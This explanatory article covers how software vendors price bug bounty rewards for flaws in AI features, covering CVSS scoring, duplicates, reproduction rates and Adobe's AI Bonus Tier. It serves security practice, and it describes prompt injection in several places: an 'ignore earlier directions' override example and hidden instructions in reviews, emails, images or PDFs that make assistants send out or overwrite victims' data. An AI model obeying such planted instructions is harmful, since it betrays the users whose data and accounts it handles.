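# How software vendors set bug bounty rewards for vulnerabilities in AI features

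## How bug bounties work and why AI features fit them poorly

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer, under published rules, to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. The company is called the vendor, and the outsiders are called researchers or hackers. Google has run a program for its web services since November 2010. Researchers are paid only for valid reports, however long they spend looking. Vendors often use a hosting platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti, which supplies the submission form, the payment system and, if the vendor wants, staff who check reports first. Some vendors check reports themselves. GitHub uses HackerOne, but one of its own security engineers reviews each submission.

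Google, Microsoft and OpenAI began extending these offers to AI products in 2023, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, and Anthropic followed in 2024 with an invitation-only program. Adobe added a separate reward tier for AI findings in May 2026. Coverage is still patchy. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16% of vendors specified which AI issues they accept or refuse, 44% did not mention AI, and 39% either dismissed AI-related reports or had no channel for disclosing flaws.

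An AI vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only by interacting with an AI model, though vendors define the category differently. Reports of these flaws are easy to confuse with reports written by an AI model, which may describe an ordinary flaw or no flaw at all. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programs reject reports, cites coverage of a flood of AI-written reports. HackerOne's growth figures from October 2025 cover flaws in AI products, and Witts (2025), in *HackerOne: 540% Rise In Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities In One Year*, gives a 210% yearly rise in valid AI-related reports. Neither trend can be used to measure the other, because a person can find a chatbot flaw by hand and a chatbot can write a report about a flaw in a login page.

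### The life of a report

Bounty programs took shape around web services, and a few classes of web flaw recur in their reward tables:

- Cross-site scripting (XSS): an attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script to another visitor, whose browser runs it.
- Broken access control: a service lets someone see or change what they have no right to, for instance when they swap one account number for another in a request.
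- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): an attacker makes a server send requests of the attacker's choosing, often to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach.
- Code injection: input that a program should treat as data runs as code or as a command. SQL injection, which targets databases, is the best-known form.

Suppose a researcher finds an XSS flaw like CVE-2026-47978 (its number in the public catalogue of known flaws) in Adobe Experience Manager, a system for managing websites. According to *CVE-2026-47978* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, an attacker with a low-privilege account can save a script in a form field, and the script may then run in the browser of anyone who opens the page.

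The researcher first has to describe the flaw clearly enough for a stranger to reproduce it. In June 2026 Adobe asked for step-by-step instructions, the exact web address, the exact payload (the input that triggers the flaw), a proof of concept, preferably on video, and a separate section on impact. If the same flaw affected several hosts within one product or domain, Adobe wanted a single report because it paid per vulnerability.

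The next step is triage, the work of checking, grading and routing reports. On programs that buy triage as a service, platform staff check reports first. They try to reproduce the flaw and confirm that it falls within the program's scope, as Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* describes. They forward reports that pass to the vendor, whose team validates them and may change the severity. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a report with no valid, reproducible issue is closed as "not applicable" and the researcher loses five reputation points, while a resolved report earns seven.

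Programs also normally don't pay for a correct report if someone else has already reported the same flaw, so rewards depend on what counts as the same flaw. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* treats two reports as duplicates if the same code fix would resolve both. By that test, ten different scripts aimed at one form field count as one flaw, while the same weakness in two fields counts as two. Web flaws are easy to count this way. When Adobe (2026) fixed CVE-2026-47978 in June, it fixed 53 other XSS flaws in the same product, gave each its own number, and credited a single researcher with 40 of the 54.

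Vulnerabilities are harder to count when the same mistake appears throughout an application. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* recommends paying in full for each of the first three reports that point to the pattern, then paying a one-time discretionary bonus for the rest.

Once a vendor accepts a report, it looks up the base reward in its reward table, and some vendors then adjust that figure. Google's rules as of February 2025 paid one and a half times the base for a report that also proposed a working mitigation and analysed the root cause, and half the base for a poor report. Some vendors pay once they confirm the flaw, and others wait until it is fixed. The vendor's engineers write the fix, someone retests it, and the report is closed as resolved. HackerOne's framework suggests resolving critical flaws within 90 days at most, high-severity flaws within 120 and all others within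 180. If a researcher later gets around the fix, HackerOne's standards treat that as a new report with a new bounty.

Vendors publish reward tables because researchers decide where to spend unpaid time partly by looking at them. GitHub's *Rewards Structure* lists $20,000 to $30,000 or more for critical flaws, such as running arbitrary commands on a production server. HackerOne's *Importance of Bounty Tables* argues that a fixed amount per severity also helps vendors by speeding up decisions and reducing haggling. This is a platform's advice to its customers and includes no figures, but the reasoning is hard to dispute, since a range of $1,000 to $3,000 encourages every researcher to expect $3,000.

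### Severity grades and CVSS

The table row that applies depends mostly on severity, the grade for how much harm a flaw allows. HackerOne's *Severity* lists five grades, from none to critical, which a researcher can pick by judgment or derive from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS, which the non-profit FIRST owns and maintains, produces a score from 0 to 10. For current versions, *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, rates scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

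Adobe gave the form-field flaw 5.4 and published the inputs as a string of abbreviations, in which "AV:N", for instance, stands for an attack vector of "network". Spelled out, the whole string reads:

| Metric | Value | Meaning for this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can work from anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
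| Privileges required (PR) | Low | The attacker needs an ordinary account |
| User interaction (UI) | Required | A victim has to open the page |
| Scope (S) | Changed | The flaw is in the website, the damage in the visitor's browser |
| Confidentiality (C) | Low | The attacker can read some data |
| Integrity (I) | Low | The attacker can alter some data |
| Availability (A) | None | The service keeps running |

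FIRST's formula gives each value a weight and combines the weights into two subscores, one for how easy the attack is (here about 2.27) and one for how much harm it does (about 2.73). It adds the subscores, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the scope has changed, and rounds up to one decimal, which gives 5.4. The score would have been 4.6 if the damage had stayed inside the website and the other seven values were the same. Scope is the least intuitive of the eight metrics, and the Eclipse Foundation uses XSS as its example of a changed scope.

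The CVSS formula is exact, but vendors use its scores differently, and they relied on judgment to grade flaws well before they had AI features to assess. A score of 5.4 is "medium" on the standard scale, but Adobe labels it "important". According to NVD, CVSS measures severity, not risk. HackerOne tells programs to raise the grade when the score understates the damage, and to rate any flaw that directly leaks several users' passport numbers as critical regardless of the formula. GitHub sets rewards by its own severity guidelines instead of CVSS and requires at least two engineers to agree on the amount.

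### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the OWASP list

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text themselves. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a user who tells a translation app to ignore its earlier directions and translate the sentence as "Haha pwned", which the app does. IBM compares this to SQL injection because both disguise a command as ordinary input.

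In the indirect form, the text arrives in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. SC Media gives the example of an instruction that an attacker hides in a product review. When a shopper asks an assistant to summarize the reviews, the assistant also carries out the instruction. This form looks much more like a conventional security flaw because the victim did nothing unusual.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce content its developer has forbidden. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes a mild example from OpenAI, a model that uses rude language. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and an older entry from the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM01* treated jailbreaking and direct injection as the same thing. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* draws a more useful distinction, treating jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as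 a method that can serve that goal or others, such as stealing data. Bounty rules depend on this distinction because many vendors pay for reports of data theft but exclude reports of rude language.

The usual reference for all this is the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for vendors, recommends the list as a starting point for deciding which AI flaws to ask researchers for. Bugcrowd (2023) drew on it when it first added language models to its own severity taxonomy. The current edition dates from August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

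1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (an AI system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search layer that feeds documents to a model)
10. Improper output handling

Prompt injection's first-place ranking is partly a matter of opinion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach the public databases. That may well be right, but recorded incidents would also be rare if practitioners were overrating the danger.

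A problem can be on the list and still not qualify for a bounty. Misinformation ranks seventh, but HackerOne suggests in its guide that vendors exclude harmless hallucinations. The category doesn't determine severity either. Bugcrowd gave prompt injection its highest baseline priority in its March 2025 taxonomy, whereas under HackerOne's sample criteria it is critical or high, depending on what the attack achieves.

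### Where AI features strain the process

Reproducing the flaw is the first step that AI features make harder. The script in Adobe's form field runs every time someone opens the page under the same conditions. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and the forbidden result on the next. The vendor may also change the model or its filters while researchers are still testing, which is why HackerOne's guide recommends freezing non-critical updates during a bounty. A triager who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal appears justified in closing the report as not reproducible. The researcher then loses five points, even though the flaw may work one time in four.

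The rule for duplicates has a different problem. It works for XSS because many payloads trace back to one field and one fix, but a chatbot's single input box accepts any text, and countless wordings can exploit the same weakness in the model. If the vendor treats them all as one flaw, the second researcher gets nothing for an attack that may be new in every important way. If it counts each wording separately, it could owe bounties without limit. Under HackerOne's standards, a vendor that blocks one XSS payload with a filter but leaves the underlying flaw in place owes a second full bounty when another payload gets through. A vendor that responds to prompt injection by blocking phrases could keep owing new bounties indefinitely. For content problems, HackerOne's guide suggests paying for the outcome instead, with a fixed sum per severity level, so a prompt that produces an image containing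 blood might earn $250, whatever its wording.

Flaws in AI features are also harder to fix. Developers can prevent most SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream, and there is no reliable way to separate them. Changing the model's behavior may require retraining it, and a different wording could still bring the behavior back. OpenAI's bounty rules in 2024 excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI will now consider flaws outside its listed categories, case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

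OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and what its output can reach. This requires redesigning the feature, which can take far longer than correcting one form field. The fix is more manageable when the attack ends in a specific action. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant change another user's account settings, the vendor can remove the assistant's permission to change them, which is much like fixing broken access control.

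## Adobe's AI Bonus Tier

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop and Acrobat, has tried two ways of paying for reports of flaws in AI features. In 2024 it used an ordinary reward scale for its image generator and added a small temporary bonus. In May 2026 it introduced a separate scale for AI findings, with a maximum of $15,000. Less than four months later it moved the whole program to another platform, where the public rules don't mention an AI tier.

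### Firefly on the ordinary scale

Firefly is Adobe's family of generative AI models, available on the Firefly website and in products such as Photoshop. Adobe added it to the bug bounty program on 1 May 2024, together with Content Credentials, the labels that record how an image was made and edited. *Adobe Adds Firefly and Content Credentials to Bug Bounty Program* (Crouse, 2024) reported rewards of $100 to $10,000, depending on the type and severity of the flaw. At first, only members of Adobe's private program could take part, and researchers had to apply to join it.

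Firefly's $10,000 maximum in 2024 was probably not a premium for AI, because Adobe had earlier set the same maximum for Adobe Commerce, its software for online shops. FireBounty, a directory of bounty programs that first listed Adobe in 2015, keeps a copy of the older policy, which had two reward tiers, both for Commerce. Adobe offered $5,000 to $10,000 for critical flaws in the software itself and $2,500 to $5,000 for critical flaws in the websites around it. In that policy, a lower tier number meant a higher reward, which stopped being true in 2026.

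Adobe told researchers to look for the AI flaws on the OWASP list, particularly prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and training data poisoning, according to SecurityWeek's *Adobe Adds Content Credentials and Firefly to Bug Bounty Program*. Daniel Ventura, who managed the Adobe team that responds to vulnerability reports, told Crouse that the biggest challenge was probably that many researchers were still "catching up to speed" with the new technology.

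Adobe introduced the bonus in July 2024, when it began paying the general public for vulnerability reports. Ventura, in *Adobe Transforms Public Vulnerability Disclosure Program into a Paid Bug Bounty Program*, listed nine eligible products, including Firefly, and published a code that added 10% to the reward for any valid report on Firefly or Content Credentials until the end of the year. The code covered any kind of flaw in those two products, so cross-site scripting on the Firefly website qualified as well as prompt injection.

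Adobe used similar codes for products that had little to do with AI. DefCamp's *Hack 4 Adobe*, the notice for a November 2024 event in Bucharest, lists a 10% code for Photoshop Web and Adobe's login system, Identity Management Services (IMS).

The 10% bonus was also too small to lead many people to learn a new specialty. Ventura wrote that the private program had received 317 unique reports and paid out over $200,000 in three months. That averages roughly $630 a report, or somewhat more per paid report if some earned nothing, so a 10% bonus on an average report would have been about $63. These figures cover all the products in the private program, so they don't show what a Firefly flaw typically earned.

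Adobe doesn't seem to have tried anything larger the following year. In its review of the program, Adobe (2025) described live hacking events and special challenges for four products, including the project-management tool Workfront, but did not mention a separate reward for AI findings.

### What the new tier offered

On 11 May 2026, Adobe announced a third bounty tier, the AI Bonus Tier, reserved for AI-related findings. The most serious critical flaws could earn up to $15,000.

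The flaw also had to be in an AI feature that Adobe had placed in scope. The announcement named 12, all in web applications:

- Acrobat: AI Assistant, PDF Spaces, Create Presentations and Create Podcast
- Firefly: the image models, the video model and custom models
- Lightroom: AI Edits and a preview of "Edit suggestions"
- Express: AI Assistant
- Photoshop: AI Assistant
- Stock: AI Studio

Adobe planned to add AI features in its mobile and desktop products during the year. Most entries in the new tier are single features, whereas the 2024 bonus covered Firefly as a whole. A flaw in Photoshop's AI Assistant could therefore qualify for the new tier, while a flaw in how Photoshop's web version handles file permissions would stay on the ordinary scale.

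Adobe described the tier as being for "AI-related findings" and also as rewarding vulnerabilities in "scoped AI assets", which makes some cases harder to place. For example, an XSS flaw in the panel that displays the AI Assistant's answers fits the second description, but arguably not the first if an attacker can trigger it without involving the model.

At the same time, Adobe updated its written policy with a section on AI scope that linked to public documentation, guidance on the attacks it most wanted to hear about, "from prompt injection to model abuse", and a list of AI findings it would not accept. These additions may matter to researchers almost as much as the money, because a higher maximum reward doesn't reduce the risk of spending a week on a jailbreak and then learning that the program excludes jailbreaks.

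Adobe's stated reasons were mostly about the researchers. It wrote that AI features bring security problems that "demand specialized expertise", that it wanted to attract people who had it, and that the $15,000 maximum recognized the skill and effort involved. This fits Ventura's remark two years earlier about researchers catching up. Adobe also mentioned the "impact" of AI security research, but it gave no evidence that flaws in AI features do more damage than other flaws with the same severity score.

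CVSS severity scores don't account for how hard a flaw was to find, and a flaw that is harder to exploit scores lower, all else being equal. A vendor that ties rewards to CVSS but wants to pay extra for skill and effort therefore has to do so outside the score, and a separate tier is a simple way to do it.

Adobe's announcement gave the tier's maximum reward, $15,000, but not the amounts for lesser flaws or the ordinary maximum at the time, so the size of the premium is uncertain. The new maximum is 50% above the $10,000 ceiling of 2024, but Adobe may have raised its ordinary rewards before the announcement. Adobe did not explain how it chose $15,000. Microsoft was offering the same amount for flaws in its Copilot assistant in 2024, according to Crouse.

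### Two flaws in Adobe Stock

Ten days after the announcement, Adobe held a live hacking event at the security conference Ekoparty in Miami. Researchers spent 21 May looking for AI vulnerabilities and submitted them through the normal program. Adobe's staff set aside the next day to check them. The three people with the most valuable findings, judged against the OWASP list, would win headphones, a Lego set or a portable speaker on top of any bounty.

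Ekoparty published the rule for deciding which scale applied. Stock, Lightroom and Workfront were "Tier 1 products", but Adobe would pay for AI findings in them "as tier 3", which was the AI Bonus Tier, with its $15,000 maximum. Under Adobe's older policy a higher tier number meant less money, but this tier was numbered 3 only because Adobe created it third.

Workfront was not among the 12 features listed in Adobe's announcement. Adobe introduced the list with the word "including", so either the full scope was already wider or Adobe extended it for the event.

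Two hypothetical flaws in Adobe Stock, the company's library of licensed images, illustrate the rule. The first is ordinary broken access control. A researcher logs in, changes the account number in a request, and can then read and alter another customer's saved projects.

The second flaw is in Stock's AI Studio. This example assumes that AI Studio can open and edit a customer's saved projects. An attacker emails the customer an image with hidden instructions. When the customer loads the image into AI Studio, the model follows the instructions, sends the projects to the attacker and overwrites them. This indirect prompt injection does the same damage as the first flaw.

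| | Web flaw | AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | Low (an ordinary account) | None |
| User interaction | None | Required (the customer loads the image) |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | High | High |
| Availability | None | None |
| CVSS score | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Scale in May 2026 | Tier 1 | Tier 3, the AI Bonus Tier |

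The scores match because the CVSS formula gives the same weight to needing an account and needing the victim's help. Both flaws have subscores of about 2.84 for ease of attack and 5.18 for harm, and the sum rounds up to 8.1. Adobe would have no reason to pay different amounts based on severity alone, but it would have looked up the two rewards in different tables only because one attack works through a model.

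The AI flaw's score is also easier to dispute. Under CVSS, attack complexity is high when an attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. If the hidden instructions work only one time in four, a triager could reasonably count the model's randomness as such a condition, which would lower the score to 6.8 and the severity from high to medium. The researcher could reply that an attacker who emails the image to 100 customers will still succeed against about 25 of them. Both positions are defensible, and which one is accepted could easily change the reward more than a 10% code would.

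Adobe offered such a code again at Ekoparty. Until 30 June, the code added 10% to rewards for eligible reports on Stock, Lightroom's web version and Workfront. If Adobe applied the 10% to the full award, the maximum for an AI finding in one of these products was $16,500.

### The move to Intigriti

Adobe ran its bug bounty program on HackerOne until the end of August 2026. On 4 August, the rival platform Intigriti announced that it would take over on 1 September. In *Intigriti named new provider for Adobe's Bug Bounty Program*, Barlow (2026) wrote that security testing had to keep pace as AI changes how companies build products, but did not describe any reward specific to AI.

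Adobe told researchers that every new report had to go through Intigriti from 1 September. It would continue to process older reports as before and honor any rewards "exactly as originally communicated". An AI finding submitted in August should therefore have kept the terms of the AI Bonus Tier. Adobe didn't say what would happen to the tier.

The public program page that Adobe now maintains on Intigriti has four tiers and five severity bands:

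| CVSS score | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1–3.9) | $150–$300 | $100–$250 | $75–$100 | $0–$100 |
| Medium (4.0–6.9) | $300–$1,500 | $250–$1,000 | $100–$500 | $100–$200 |
| High (7.0–8.9) | $1,500–$7,500 | $1,500–$5,000 | $500–$1,500 | $200–$500 |
| Critical (9.0–9.4) | $7,500–$10,000 | $5,000–$7,500 | $1,500–$3,000 | $500–$750 |
| Exceptional (9.5–10.0) | $10,000–$15,000 | $7,500–$10,000 | $3,000–$5,000 | $750–$1,000 |

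The standard CVSS scale has no "exceptional" band. Splitting the critical range lets Adobe keep its highest rewards for a small group of flaws.

The maximum is still $15,000, but it now applies to Tier 1 and has no AI label. Tier 3 stops at $5,000. In May, tier 3 was the name of the AI scale, as in the Ekoparty rule, but nothing on the public page connects the new Tier 3 with AI. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that Adobe has cut its top AI reward.

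With a score of 8.1, either of the invented flaws in Stock could earn the researcher up to $7,500 in Tier 1 but no more than $500 in Tier 4. If a triager lowered the AI flaw's score to 6.8, its maximum reward in Tier 1 would fall to $1,500.

If Adobe does use this grid for AI findings, even a serious prompt injection in Tier 1 could earn less than $15,000. For example, an injection might need no account, cause damage beyond the AI feature (a changed scope, in CVSS terms) and let the attacker steal and alter data at will. If the victim still has to open a file or ask a question, it scores 9.3 and earns at most $10,000. To reach the top band, it would have to either work without any action by the victim or also disrupt the service at least slightly, which would raise the score to 9.6.

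Adobe's rules on account takeover could limit some AI rewards further. Adobe counts a takeover in full when grading a flaw if the attacker crosses from one customer organization into another, or takes over many accounts without each victim having to act. If each attack compromises only one account, Adobe grades the underlying flaw as if there had been no takeover, then adds a discretionary bonus for the first researcher to report the technique. Later reports of a similar technique don't get the bonus.

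Adobe wrote these rules for takeovers in general, but they would naturally apply to indirect prompt injection. A document with hidden instructions might compromise everyone who asks an assistant to summarize it. Because each person has to open the document and ask, Adobe's rules seem to treat this as a series of single-account takeovers, even if the document reaches thousands of people. Adobe also pays in full only for the first two reports of the same pattern of weakness, which may reduce what later researchers earn.

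It is not publicly known where AI features now sit in the grid. The public page doesn't name an AI tier or show which products belong to which tier. Under its rules, scope depends on the affected asset and the demonstrated impact, but Adobe could still treat an AI feature as an asset of its own, as it did in May. At the end of September, the program's updates page had only a launch notice welcoming researchers, with no mention of rewards (Adobe, 2026).

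The AI tier's absence from the Intigriti page is weak evidence that Adobe has ended the bonus, because Adobe has left the tier off a public page before while still paying for AI findings. In June 2026, about six weeks after Adobe launched the AI Bonus Tier, the bug bounty page on its own website still described payout ranges for "tier 1 and 2 products" only, although the AI tier existed and the Ekoparty code was still valid. Adobe may have kept the bonus under another name, moved AI features into the four ordinary tiers, or dropped the premium.

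## What counts as a payable AI vulnerability

A vendor has to decide whether an AI finding qualifies for a reward before it can look up the amount. Most vendors ask whether the attack depends on an AI model, whether it harms anyone besides the attacker, whether it works reliably and whether someone has already reported it. Jailbreaks do poorly on most of these criteria, so the vendors that pay for them mostly do so in private contests with their own rules.

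### The model has to be part of the attack

Google has the clearest definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google counts an issue as AI-related if interacting with a language model or another generative AI system is an integral part of it. An email with hidden instructions that make Gemini, Google's assistant, forward the victim's messages would count. A flaw that let someone read a stranger's old Gemini chats by changing an account number would not, because the attacker never has to interact with the model.

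Whether a data leak counts as an AI vulnerability can depend on how the attacker gets the data. Microsoft has a category called inferential information disclosure for attacks that use the model itself to work out information about its training data, its design or other people's inputs. If an attacker gets the same information from a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft treats it as ordinary information disclosure.

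Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists AI flaws and web flaws in the same table, so a researcher who misjudges the category may still be paid. OpenAI runs two programs and lets its staff move reports between them. Its Safety Bug Bounty is meant for "AI-specific" scenarios, but OpenAI (2026) also accepts reports of ways to evade an account ban or get past controls on automated use, which needn't involve a model. Reports of users reaching data beyond their permissions go to the older security program.

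### Someone else has to be harmed

Microsoft doesn't normally pay for prompt injection in Copilot unless it has a security impact on users other than the attacker. A user who types an instruction that makes Copilot ignore its rules and talk like a pirate affects nobody else. But if the user plants an instruction on a web page, and Copilot follows it while summarizing the page for another person and sends out that person's data, the finding may qualify for a reward. In August 2023, Microsoft already excluded ways of tampering with a model that affected only the attacker, and assigned a higher severity to those that could affect other users (Microsoft, 2023).

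Microsoft also excludes leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Google's 2023 criteria accepted such leaks only if the prompt contained sensitive information. That seems the more careful rule, because a system prompt is worth protecting only if it contains something sensitive, such as a password. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

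The harm must also be real. A chatbot can print convincing results for a program it never ran, and both Microsoft and OpenAI exclude such cases. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI told researchers who thought they had run code outside its sandbox (the isolated environment where ChatGPT is allowed to run code) to include the output of a command that identifies the operating system. If the output showed a particular version from 2016, their code was still running inside the sandbox.

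A vulnerability can also harm the vendor. Google's 2023 criteria covered the theft of a confidential model's exact architecture or weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned). OpenAI accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning.

Google pays for indirect prompt injection that leads to data theft or a rogue action (an unauthorized change to a victim's account or data), but it excludes direct injection and content problems such as jailbreaks. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples, an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. News coverage has blurred this difference between attacking oneself and attacking others. In October 2025, Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek's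 *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* both reported that prompt injections were out of scope, which is wrong if taken literally.

SecurityWeek's article lists attacks that modify a victim's account among the findings Google wants. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* includes prompt injection among the eligible flaws. A researcher who read only that Google excluded prompt injection could have skipped Google's highest-paying category.

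### How often an attack has to work

OpenAI is unusual in setting a minimum reproduction rate. If an attacker's text hijacks a victim's AI agent (a system that acts on the user's behalf, for instance in a browser), the behavior must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts that rate should be based on, which matters a good deal.

Suppose a triager makes ten attempts and wants to see at least five successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k successes is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. Adding up the results for k = 5 to k = 10 gives the chance of passing:

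| True success rate | Expected successes in ten | Chance of at least five | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 15% | 97% |
| 50% | 5 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 8 | 99% | Almost 100% |

An attack that works half the time would fail this check 38% of the time. More attempts wouldn't help, because the attack's true success rate is exactly at the threshold. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least 50 successes is still only 54%. A longer test is much better at screening out an attack that works 30% of the time, which would almost never succeed 50 times in 100. If the researcher and the triager each made ten attempts and both had to see at least five successes, an attack that works half the time would pass only 39% of the time. A researcher therefore needs an attack that works well over half the time to be reasonably sure of passing.

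The 50% threshold measures reliability and takes no account of harm. As with the image emailed to Adobe Stock customers, an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying more victims, and at 30% ten are nearly always enough. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the requirement "far too high of a burden" for a similar reason. It also quotes a more lenient passage from OpenAI's detailed rules, which accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher then has to show that the result was not a fluke, and a log of 30 successes in 100 attempts ought to be enough. The more lenient rule is arguably better than a fixed cutoff because it allows a serious result to make up for an unreliable attack.

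Vendors have good reasons, though, to want a flaw to be reproducible at some minimum rate. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024), Google employees Brown and Jaycox explain that when a triager can't reproduce a report, the triager may be doing something wrong, the report may be mistaken, or the flaw may appear about once in every hundred tries. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred flaw at least once, the triager would have to try about 300 times.

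Unreliable flaws also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. If an attack used to succeed 80% of the time, the chance of it failing ten times in a row if the fix did nothing is about one in ten million. For an attack that succeeded 30% of the time, the chance is about one in 35, and for one that succeeded 1% of the time, it is about 90%.

Randomness isn't the only reason AI flaws are hard to reproduce. According to Brown and Jaycox, closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and further training can make an issue disappear and later come back. Even a well-written report with a clear video sometimes isn't enough to reproduce the issue. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers for the conversation's ID, which they can get by typing "/id" into the chat, and requires flaws to be reproducible on the latest version of the product. Adobe also requires reports to be reproducible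 but doesn't set a minimum success rate.

CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. The nearest metric, attack complexity, can only be low or high. If a triager rates unreliable prompt injections as high complexity, one that works 50% of the time gets the same score as one that works 5% of the time. Version 4.0 adds a metric called attack requirements, which covers attacks that may need several launches before they succeed, but it also has only two values. A vendor that wants to distinguish between success rates of 5% and 50% has to do so outside the CVSS score.

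Intigriti argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings, but that AI safety findings need criteria specific to each customer. The split makes sense because CVSS measures harm to data and systems. Stolen files are a loss of confidentiality whether the thief used SQL injection or a hidden prompt. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, however, data and systems may be unaffected, which leaves little for CVSS to score.

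A 50% threshold wouldn't suit every AI flaw. Microsoft counts inferential disclosure only if an attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy. If half of 1,000 people's records went into a model's training data, an attacker could guess whether each person's record was included by tossing a coin and would be right about 50% of the time.

### Who gets paid when many prompts exploit one weakness

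Adobe's current rules count reports with the same root cause as a single finding. If one flaw is reachable in several places and the same fix would resolve them all, Adobe pays one bounty. If the reports reveal a pattern of weakness in different parts of the same product, each of which may need its own fix, Adobe pays the first two valid reports in full, each at its own severity. This limit of two applies to all researchers combined. Anyone who reports the pattern later gets an acknowledgment, such as Hall of Fame points, but no money.

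Adobe's own example involves three services in one product, and it carries over to AI features. Imagine that three researchers each hide instructions in a PDF. One hijacks Acrobat's AI Assistant, another hijacks the tool that turns documents into presentations, and another hijacks the tool that turns them into podcasts. Suppose each finding would be worth $5,000 on its own:

- If a single change to the code that feeds documents to the model fixes all three, Adobe pays $5,000 to whoever reported first.
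- If each tool needs its own fix, Adobe pays $10,000 in total, and the third researcher gets points.

The researchers can't see Adobe's code, so they can't know in advance which case applies. For prompt injection, Adobe's engineers may not know either until they have tried to fix it. For example, filtering hidden text out of PDFs might stop all three attacks but miss a variant that hides the text in a chart.

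Adobe's rule on duplicates could matter even more for prompt injection. Once someone has reported a vulnerability or its impact, Adobe treats a later report of the same flaw or a "materially similar impact chain" in the same component as a duplicate. Two different injections that both make an assistant email a customer's files to the attacker might therefore count as one, even if blocking the first would leave the second working. This protects Adobe from paying repeatedly for rewordings of the same attack, but it gives researchers little reason to look for new injections that have an impact someone has already reported.

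Microsoft limits payment at an earlier stage. It typically doesn't pay Copilot bounties for vulnerability patterns or categories for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This exclusion probably isn't meant to cover prompt injection as a whole, even though any company with an AI assistant is presumably looking for a general defense against it. If it were, Microsoft wouldn't need to separately exclude injections that affect only the attacker. But its list of exclusions doesn't name the patterns under investigation, so a researcher may learn that a flaw fits one of them only after reporting it.

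The argument for this exclusion is that a tenth example of a known weakness rarely changes what the engineers do. Extra examples can still help test a broad mitigation, but researchers may not submit them because Microsoft doesn't pay for them under these terms.

### Why vendors usually exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks when it launched its first bounty program in 2023. It argued that safety issues were not discrete bugs it could fix directly, TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported at the time. The program made an exception for problems with an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on an in-scope service, according to TechTarget. By 2024 OpenAI's exclusions included getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things, and write malicious code. OpenAI asked people to report these through a separate form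 and said it would not pay for them, although it might reward academic research on model safety in very limited cases.

Google's 2023 criteria excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session, which had a separate reporting channel. They also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer that was already available online. Brown and Jaycox later gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they typically affect only the user's own session; they are hard to tell apart, which is a problem because only the first reporter gets paid; and any model may have infinitely many.

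Google kept the exclusion in 2025 and added a practical argument for it. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that each product's feedback tool records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behavior and carry out long-term training across the whole model.

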